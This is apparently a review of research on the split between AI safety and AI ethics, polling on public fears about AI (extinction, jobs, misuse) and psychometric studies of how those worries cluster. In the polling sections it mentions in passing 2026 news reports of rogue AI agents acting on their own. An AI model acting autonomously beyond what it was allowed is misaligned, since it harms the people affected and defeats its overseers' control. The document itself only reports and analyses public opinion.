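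*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into causal steps and tests each one. Talk of existential risk supposedly brings hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. For each effect, proponents have to show that it happens, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it distracts from present harms. For example, investors might have invested heavily in AI in 2023 simply because ChatGPT was selling. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms. But it points out that companies have recently shown strong public concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

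The theory that talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation fits American politics in 2026 badly. If it were true, opponents of regulation should have encouraged such talk. Instead Trump called the danger a hoax, while Sanders, who took it seriously, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A narrower version of the theory could still be true. A company might welcome strict rules for future machines but fight rules for the products it sells today. Testing this would require comparing the company's lobbying on both kinds of bill.

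### Two research fields that seldom meet

Researchers on AI safety and AI ethics mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

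They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent in a network of the same shape with the field labels shuffled.

The separation is real but less extreme than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of authors in the network as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields. This measure is crude, since one paper that mentions both fairness and robustness is enough to make its author mixed. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite holds the fields together. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 53 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration is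 a feature of the network in general.

None of this shows that one field has taken anything from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but that is not evidence that heart surgery takes resources from dermatology. Showing displacement would require evidence that researchers left ethics for safety, that a shared budget shifted between them, or that work on ethics fell below its earlier trend as safety grew. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one source of the tension and say they do not try to judge it. Their collection contains 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. These counts do not suggest that one field is crowding out the other, although two of the twelve conferences specialize in ethics.

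The separation between the fields may even be slight evidence against displacement, because fields that draw on different people and funders have less to take from each other. But they can still compete for the same students, journalists and ministers, and co-authorship doesn't measure that competition.

Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers from the two fields by how they dealt with each other. They counted 95.4 per cent as disengaged, usually because they ignored the other field or mentioned it only in passing. Another 72 discussed both fields' concerns without really connecting them, and 59 tried to join them. Only 32 confronted the other field outright, for example by arguing that a focus on future threats obscures harms happening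 now. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field.

The classification is somewhat uncertain. The model's scores and the researchers' scores agreed only moderately at first, and agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. "Disengaged" is also too harsh a label for someone who writes about face recognition and has no reason to mention superintelligence. Still, 32 such papers is far fewer than one would expect from the quarrels between the two fields in 2023.

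For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference that brings safety and ethics together. The study was about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments, so its findings on the divide between safety and ethics were incidental. One interviewee said that the methods differ but "the mental structure is the same", and another said that the goals are aligned. In the survey, technical researchers, social researchers and governance specialists gave similar severity ratings to four AI risks, including human extinction.

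They were more concerned about resources. One governance researcher thought the joint conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". A doctoral student described working social questions into a thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research, because the student's adviser cared about benchmarks and reaching AGI. Bo and colleagues point out that several past grant programmes, including one from OpenAI, mainly supported technical alignment work.

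This is the most direct testimony that resources are uneven, but it comes from a handful of people at an event for those who already want to cross the divide. Critics who think extinction is a fantasy were probably not there. The complaints are also as much about method as about subject. One interviewee put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000, while another had given up a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000, as it would have for a safety researcher.

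## What people say worries them about AI

How worried the public seems about AI depends on whether a poll asks if people are concerned about it or which issues matter most to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About four months earlier, only 6 per cent of American voters had put AI among their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

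Polls on AI risk mostly use three types of question. Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, so they show what comes to mind without prompting. Rating questions have people judge how likely, serious or worrying a named danger is. Forced-choice questions make people choose between stated options, so they show which option worries people more.

### Answers in people's own words

The best open-ended evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew asked them to rate AI's risks and benefits for society and then give the main reason for their rating. 57 per cent rated the risks high or very high, and 25 per cent rated the benefits that way. The table shows the reasons given by people who rated the risks high, with a rough conversion into shares of all adults.

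| Main reason for seeing high risks | Share of those people | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lost human skills and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Unreliable information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 17% | 10% |
| Crime and other malicious use | 11% | 6% |

The most common worry was that AI would make people lazy, or less able to think creatively or critically. One teacher was afraid that children would never go through the struggle of real learning. Experts give this kind of harm less attention. In the MIT repository of AI risks, the closest category, human-computer interaction, was the second least mentioned of seven.

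Not all of the 17 per cent who worried about control were thinking of machines that disobey. Pew illustrates this answer with a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, and that the technology would advance faster than people could foresee its effects. He could have meant loss of control in the strict sense or, equally, that legislators act too slowly.

Job loss is not among the main reasons Pew describes, but it was the most common fear in a smaller study. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans, matched to the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to write down their fears and hopes about AI. When the researchers sorted the answers into themes, reduced employment came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, misinformation 55 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times, bias 26 times and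 loss of privacy 17 times.

The study's abstract says that the public "fears AI getting out of control" and doesn't mention jobs. But participants raised jobs almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI, which accounts for only about a tenth of the 493 fears in the published count. Adding the 19 mentions of AI becoming conscious would bring that total to 68, still less than half the figure for jobs.

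The abstract may reflect another part of the study, in which participants chose between pairs of hopes and fears taken from interviews with 100 influential people in AI. Moreira and colleagues describe the interviewees who best matched the public as concerned with control, a word they use broadly enough to include fairness and respect for human rights. A reader who saw only the abstract would probably think of runaway machines instead.

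Pew and Moreira's team may have got different rankings partly because they asked different questions. Pew asked for one main reason, and its figures above cover only people who thought the risks were high. Moreira and colleagues asked all respondents about their fears and let them mention several.

The researchers also grouped the answers differently. Pew put lost skills and lost connections together, while Moreira and colleagues had separate themes for a decline in inventive thinking (42 mentions), overreliance on AI (20) and weaker social ties (11). Combined, these three would have had 73 mentions and ranked second, ahead of irresponsible use, a theme that combined crime, surveillance, exploitation by companies, energy use and copyright. Which fear ranks first therefore depends partly on how the concerns are grouped, as it does in lists that experts write.

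### Naming the causes of human extinction

Some surveys ask a narrower open-ended question about what might wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the categories. After weighting the results to match the adult population, they estimated that 58 per cent of adults would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics, and 25 per cent asteroids and other cosmic events. Only 9 per cent would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters.

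The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about the danger from AI, has asked Americans almost the same question four times, most recently with about 300 participants. The share who named AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest survey. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not.

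The Observatory treats these figures as a measure of awareness, but someone can know the argument about AI well and still think that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to end humanity. The Observatory accepts this but doubts that it makes much difference. It also calls its method rough. Some participants do not take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, so it does not find the 24 per cent very meaningful by itself, and the rise in the figure is more informative.

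People are more likely to name AI as a threat when a survey lists it. In 2023 the polling company YouGov gave Britons a list of threats and let them choose up to three likely causes of extinction. About 17 per cent chose robots or AI, nearly twice the share that Rethink Priorities found a year later without a list. The opposite was true of climate change, which 38 per cent chose from the list and 58 per cent named unprompted. People given the list chose about two threats on average, while most people in the open-ended survey gave three answers, so AI scored higher with the list even though one would expect every threat to score lower.

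Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations, both of which it calls speculative. People may not think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see from a list that it is an acceptable answer.

YouGov used the same kind of list in the United States in August 2025, and 16 per cent chose AI. More people chose nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18 per cent to 12). But 56 per cent of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, so more Republicans had a choice left for another threat. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely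 to name AI and less likely than most to name climate change.

Without that limit, the party difference reversed. When people rated the risks of AI in isolation in September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called them very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two polls were a year apart, so opinions may also have changed. Even so, the list alone is not enough to conclude that Republicans feared AI more.

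### Rating one danger at a time

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, while 5 per cent expected more.

Many of these people do not expect to lose their own jobs. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 Americans that spring, allows a comparison.

| Expectation or concern | Share |
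|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs in my industry (workers only) | 41% |
| Concerned about losing my own job, hours or pay to AI (workers only) | 36% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 46% |
| AI's effects on my own life will be negative | 28% |

People report less worry as the questions become more personal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier, when Americans expected job losses but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Most people who say AI will destroy jobs are predicting what will happen to the economy, and some may not be worried for themselves at all.

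Many people also worry about other harms. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI mostly hurt privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. YouGov asked about technology in general rather than AI, and found that 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 79 per cent about children's development. Concern that a technology would end the human race was also common, at 41 per cent, but well below these.

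It is hard to tell which concerns about AI matter most to people when they rate all of them highly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A campaigner against superintelligent AI and a trade union could both correctly cite this poll as evidence of public support.

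Chapman University asks Americans about many fears and ranks the results. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that in spring 2026, the fear that AI would harm the political process came third, just behind another world war, and the fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. The highest-ranked AI fears were therefore about harm to institutions that Americans already distrust.

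Poll results vary most on human survival. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 38 per cent were very concerned about human survival and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned.

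Part of the gap between 27, 63 and 73 per cent comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully call it unlikely, rate the risk as moderate, and say they are very concerned. That person would be counted in the second and third figures but not the first. The September polls also followed a summer of alarming news, and the three samples differed.

Survey answers remain ambiguous even when people are asked for a probability. Rethink Priorities cites an earlier survey of its own in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Reporting only the median would hide how many people thought the danger was remote.

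People may also agree with statements they have barely thought about. Android Central (2025) headlined its report on a YouGov poll for Yahoo with the claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also thought destruction likely, at least 11 per cent gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since people could do terrible damage with a fairly limited AI. But few of the 11 per cent can have had MIRI's argument in mind, because it depends on AI surpassing humans.

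### When people have to choose

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI, and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm.

CBS News and YouGov found the same order earlier that month when they asked people to rate each worry separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. The forced-choice question also shows that people who hold both worries lean towards misuse. That question was asked shortly after widely reported cases of agents acting on their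 own, so a lack of awareness is very unlikely to explain why fewer people chose autonomous agents.

The 52 per cent would include both someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic and someone who fears fraud, so it cannot be read as the share of people who are unconcerned about extinction. The two options also overlap, since a criminal could release an agent that then attacks targets of its own.

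Quinnipiac offered only two dangers, which made both look more important than they do in other surveys. In its poll, 33 per cent chose autonomous agents, about twice the share of worried people who gave control as their main reason in Pew's survey. Some of that 33 per cent might have chosen job loss or the decline of human skills if those had been options.

Polls of political priorities measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25 per cent of all voters both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2 per cent who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. The figure for all other voters was about one in eighteen, and the numbers are too small and rounded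 for the difference to mean anything. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as an important political issue.

### How concern can be widespread and still come last

The same danger gets very different figures as the task changes.

| What people had to do | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI among their two top political issues | American voters, June 2026 | 6% |
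| Name three likely causes of extinction without a list | British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | American adults, August 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| Judge whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | American voters, June 2026 | 27% said likely |
| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | American adults, September 2026 | 63% said at least moderate |
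| Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | American adults, September 2026 | 73% said very or somewhat |

The simplest explanation is that people can worry about many things but can put only one of them first. Suppose everyone in a town rates their worry about job loss at nine out of ten, fraud at eight and extinction at seven. They would all truthfully tell a pollster that extinction worries them, and with no change of mind, they would all name job loss if asked for their main worry.

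People also have to think of a danger before they can name it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while only 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. A person who thinks of a chatbot will naturally think of homework, wrong answers and fake pictures. That person has to imagine a different kind of machine to answer a question about threats to human survival.

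Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press when it interviewed him about its poll that his main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, but said he had no way to control where AI was going. He would probably count as worried in a poll about killer machines, even though he would name jobs first.

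Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks such dangers stay theoretical until people see an effect on their own lives. He expects opinion to move quickly if that happens, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. One comparison is not much evidence, and Jain says nobody yet knows what AI will do to politics, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 6 per cent as permanent.

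A politician can infer from a high concern rating that few voters would object to action on a danger, but not that many would demand it. People can also be sincerely concerned about a danger without ranking it among their top political issues. Most people don't list house fires, for example, but they would be furious with a government that closed the fire brigade.

### Did worry grow between 2025 and autumn 2026?

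Americans heard a lot about dangerous AI between the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the news of the Medicare breach in late September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Some of this probably affected opinion, but showing that it did requires asking people the same question before and after.

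Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single point in time, and names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that allow comparison over time. The table shows changes where the pollster asked matching questions.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
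| AI will lead to fewer American jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

The figures in the first two rows come from Pew, which finished its interviews before the Hugging Face break-in, so reports of rogue agents cannot explain them. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase in general concern came between 2021 and 2023. Only adults under 30 have kept growing more worried, and the share of them who expect fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

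The last two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried, and by September 2026 they were 17 points apart because only liberals had become more worried. Reports of rogue agents may have contributed, but both groups could read them. One possible reason for the gap is that liberals have less trust than conservatives in an administration that dismisses the danger. The comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the change came in the last few months.

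The starting date matters too, because concern about extinction has not risen steadily. YouGov found in 2023 that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reported that the figure was 36 per cent by the end of 2024. It rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov (2025). A comparison that starts in 2023 therefore shows concern falling over the next year, while one that starts in late 2024 shows it rising. The rise began well before the incidents of 2026.

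The nearest thing to a before-and-after test is a Quinnipiac question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm had grown by March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll, and was little changed at 53 per cent in late September, despite the events in between. This suggests that the news had not made people much gloomier about AI in general. Fear of rogue AI could still have grown, since a person can expect chatbots to be harmless in daily life and still become more afraid of what comes later.

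Differences between polls are weak evidence that concern about AI has risen, because the questions were worded differently. On human survival, YouGov's figure was 36 per cent in late 2024 and Quinnipiac's was 73 per cent. But YouGov asked whether AI would cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is much easier to agree with. On jobs, 62 per cent of Americans told YouGov in August 2025 that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and 64 per cent told it the following spring that the number of jobs would fall. These questions also differ, and a two-point gap could easily be chance.

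Surveys show that more Americans expect job losses than in 2024, and more liberals fear for human survival than in 2023. Worry about rogue agents may well have risen sharply in autumn 2026, but there is no comparable survey question from 2025 to measure the increase against.

### Britain and other countries

British opinion on AI has moved in the same general direction as American opinion. In 2016 only 5 per cent of Britons chose robots or AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction, and YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise in the year of the extinction statement. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings of September 2026, again reported growing worry.

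There is little evidence from other countries. The Seismic Foundation has surveyed five countries, and the Existential Risk Observatory asked both Dutch and American participants its question about extinction. According to Rethink Priorities, about 11 per cent of the Dutch named AI, compared with 7 per cent of the Americans. The samples were a few hundred people, so the gap is weak evidence that the Dutch were more worried, but it suggests that the idea that AI could cause extinction was no more familiar in the United States, where most AI companies are based.

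Attitudes to AI may differ more between richer and poorer countries. Moreira and colleagues cite a study by Kapania and others, who surveyed and interviewed internet users in India and found them optimistic about AI, in contrast to Western scepticism. Internet users are not typical of India as a whole, and the study came before the incidents of 2026. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American worries. A factory worker in Ohio with a steady job and a family doctor may worry mainly about losing them to AI, while someone with neither may hope AI can help provide them.

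## Do people have one general worry or several separate ones?

A poll can rank people's worries about AI without showing whether the same people hold all of them. If people who fear job loss also tend to fear disinformation and loss of control, a general unease about AI may explain all three fears. If people with one of these fears are no more likely than others to have the rest, the concerns are separate.

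Suppose two groups of four people rate their worry about job loss, disinformation and loss of control, each out of ten. Each cell gives one person's three scores in that order.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Second person | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 4, 3 |
| Third person | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 8, 3 |
| Fourth person | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 7 |
| Average | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |

A poll would produce the same ranking for both groups. But in Group A, two people worry more about everything and two worry less, while in Group B, a person's fear of job loss doesn't predict their fear of disinformation.

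### Measuring how worries go together

Correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Every pair of worries has a correlation of 1 in Group A and 0 in Group B. Average levels of worry don't affect correlation, so two fears can be perfectly correlated even if people fear one, such as fraud, far more than the other, such as conscious robots.

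A survey with many questions produces many correlations between pairs of answers. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden influences, called factors, that could together account for all these correlations. If one factor accounts for most of them, researchers usually interpret it as a general attitude.

Cronbach's alpha is a simpler figure that researchers use to decide whether they can reasonably add several answers into one score. Its standardised form depends only on the number of questions, k, and their average correlation, r:

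α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and reported an alpha of 0.87 for a scale of concerns about AI. Its eight questions each covered a possible outcome: a robot doctor that recommends cancer treatment, a threatened job, fake election material, phone scams, over-policing, robot kittens that teach small children to read, conscious robots, and robots that care for the elderly.

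Rearranging the formula gives the average correlation:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.87 / (8 − 7 × 0.87) ≈ 0.46

The result is approximate because the more common version of alpha also depends on how widely the answers to each question vary. A correlation of 0.46 is substantial but far from perfect. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 65 per cent of the people in the more worried half on one question would also be in the more worried half on another, compared with 50 per cent if the worries were unrelated. Two worries have only about a fifth of their variation in common, which is the square of the correlation.

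### Why a high alpha is not enough

An alpha of 0.87 does not prove that a single attitude lies behind the answers. Four of the eight questions are about robots and four are about other uses of AI. If answers within each set had a correlation of 0.8, but answers from different sets had a correlation of only 0.2, the average correlation over all 28 pairs of questions would be 0.46 and alpha would still be 0.87. People would then have one worry about robots and a largely separate one about other uses of AI. Even if the two sets were unrelated, alpha would be 0.81.

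Alpha also rises as researchers add questions. Twenty questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 would have an alpha of 0.83. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a Chinese survey that also used eight questions on AI's risks, alpha was 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.36.

A survey of university music students found a high alpha alongside several factors. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* reports an alpha of 0.95 for 21 questions about AI anxiety, but the answers fitted a model with four factors: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its risks to society, and dealing with human-like machines.

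Other researchers have found a single main factor. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research and decision-making tools, asked people about 16 concerns, including job loss and plagiarism, and found one strongly dominant factor. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, designed their questionnaire on the assumption that the threat people see depends on what an AI system does and where it is used. But a one-factor model fitted best when Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a version of the questionnaire to two samples of Chinese adults (654 and 1,483 people).

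Palm and colleagues also found a single factor in a different set of five questions about whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. That is evidence that people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about AI in general, but it does not establish that the eight fears have a common source.

Part of any general factor may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, so answers to a row of questions that all begin "how concerned are you" will be correlated. But answers to single questions are also partly random, which makes real connections between worries look weaker than they are.

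### Four groups of Americans

Latent class analysis sorts people by their whole pattern of answers instead of looking for factors. It looks for groups within which the answers are unrelated, so that group membership explains why people with one worry tend to have others. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, April 2026) applied this method to answers that 5,255 American adults gave Pew Research Center in August 2024. The analysis used six questions about specific risks: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. Three more covered excitement or concern, trust in AI, and regulation.

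| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with 46 to 63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat" concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very" concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely" concerned |

The figures from Rafe and colleagues suggest that Americans simply range from low to high concern, although the researchers conclude that these groups differ in kind. On all six risks, the typical level of concern rises from one group to the next, and no group is worried about job loss but unconcerned about impersonation. Concern varies somewhat by risk even in the most alarmed group, whose members had a 94 per cent chance of answering "extremely concerned" for impersonation and misuse of personal information but a 74 per cent chance for job loss.

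Sorting people into groups does not show that the groups are separate types. Sorting adults by arm length, leg length and shoe size would probably produce a small, a medium and a large group, although height varies continuously. There are signs that the groups found by Rafe and colleagues also divide a continuous range. The main measure of fit kept improving as they went from one group to seven, and they settled on four partly because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5 per cent of the sample. Within the four groups, 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related, so the groups do not fully explain why the worries go together.

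The six worries were moderately associated with one another. Cramér's V, which measures the association between categorical answers on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 across the pairs. The strongest link was between misuse of personal information and inaccurate information. Job loss was linked about as closely to weaker human connection as to any other worry. The specific worries were more weakly linked, at 0.20 to 0.27, to whether people were more concerned or excited about AI overall. One might expect these links to be stronger if a single general unease produced all the answers, but the comparison is rough because the questions had different numbers of possible answers.

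People in the Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as bigger problems than the two least worried groups did. The differences were small (for aggressive driving, about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale), but they suggest that some apparent unease about AI is a tendency to worry about many things, or to choose the strongest answer.

Answers about whether AI or humans drive better did not fit this pattern. Moderate Skeptics were the most doubtful about AI drivers, which Rafe and colleagues attribute to distrust. But only 46 per cent of them distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68 per cent of Concerned Pragmatists and 79 per cent of the Extreme Alarm group. Something more specific than general distrust must have affected their answers about driving.

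### Do other profiles differ in level or in kind?

*Latent profile analysis of AI anxiety among medical imaging students* found more direct evidence that people differ mainly in how much they worry. Its 488 students fell into three groups, with low (11 per cent), medium (66 per cent) and high (23 per cent) anxiety. All three groups were more anxious about job replacement and risks to society than about learning to use AI and human-like machines. Average scores on these four kinds of anxiety correlated at 0.79 to 0.96 between groups, so the fears ranked in nearly the same order at every level.

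A specific worry about AI can also exist without general anxiety. *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance*, a study of psychology students and psychotherapy trainees, placed 17.6 per cent of participants in a group that had low anxiety about AI at work but worried about coming to depend on it and losing their ability to reason. A single anxiety score would have classed them as unworried. Students entering these professions have particular reasons to think about AI, so these results are weak evidence about the general public.

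The number and kind of groups also depend on what researchers ask. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues asked a national sample of 2,700 American adults about AI's benefits as well as its risks. Rafe and colleagues report that this produced five groups: negative (33.3 per cent), ambivalent (28.5), tepid (24.0), ambiguous (7.5) and indifferent (6.6). Such a study can separate people who expect both great harm and great benefit from those who expect only harm, but a survey about risks alone would put them all in the alarmed group.

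### What people connect and what they miss

People can have a general unease about AI and still think of quite specific harms when they picture a particular use. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The 24 stories covered 12 ways such a system or its users can go wrong, with two stories for each. Half the participants read only what someone was using Waso for and had to imagine what might go wrong, while the other half also read about the failure. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

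Two of the stories involve the same failure, a lack of common sense. In one, Waso says that no African country begins with K, which spoils a list of quiz questions. In the other, it suggests a recipe with nuts for a friend who has a nut allergy. Participants mostly thought of false beliefs spreading in the first case and bodily injury in the second. They named similar consequences whether or not they had read about the failure, so they seem to have linked the danger more to the situation than to the fault in the software.

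Participants were much better at noticing bad output than at tracing problems to how companies build and release AI. When they were asked to imagine a failure, 28 per cent of their answers mentioned poor output and 27 per cent mentioned invented information. Few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. But when Li and colleagues described failures caused by how people use AI, participants tended to rate them as more likely than other failures. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays thought it very likely. People can therefore find a danger plausible even if they didn't mention it in their own answers.

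When asked about AI's overall impact, participants who mentioned harms mostly named damage to the environment or effects on society, such as job losses. When considering the particular situations in the stories, they also thought of injuries, financial losses and punishment for using AI without permission. This is some evidence that people have more separate concerns than they list unprompted.

The sample was unusual, since 93 per cent used generative AI. Each participant also saw only one story, so the study cannot show whether people who feared injury in one situation would also have feared losing money in another.

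### Dread, unfamiliarity and benefit

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on the same scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. Two qualities recur: "dread risk", the sense that a hazard is severe and hard to control, and "unknown risk", the sense that it is new and poorly understood. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) reports that ordinary people's judgements of risk follow dread closely, and that hazards high on both qualities are very likely to attract public discussion.

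AI seems to fit this description, because it is new and people feel they have little control over it. But most of the evidence here is about familiarity and benefit, and little of it measures dread of AI directly. Palm and colleagues found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were less concerned. Using AI may reassure people, or those who were never worried may be more willing to try it. Knowing more about AI does not always reassure people. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

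The evidence on benefit is stronger. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,100 Germans rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements and rated how likely, risky, useful and positive each one was. The riskier people thought a statement was, the less useful they tended to find it, with a correlation of −0.52. Together, the risk and benefit ratings accounted for about 96 per cent of the differences in how positively people rated the statements, and benefit counted for somewhat more than risk.

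The same pattern appeared when Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements. Those who saw more risk in AI on average also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. One explanation is that people have a general attitude toward AI that shapes how they judge both its risks and its benefits.

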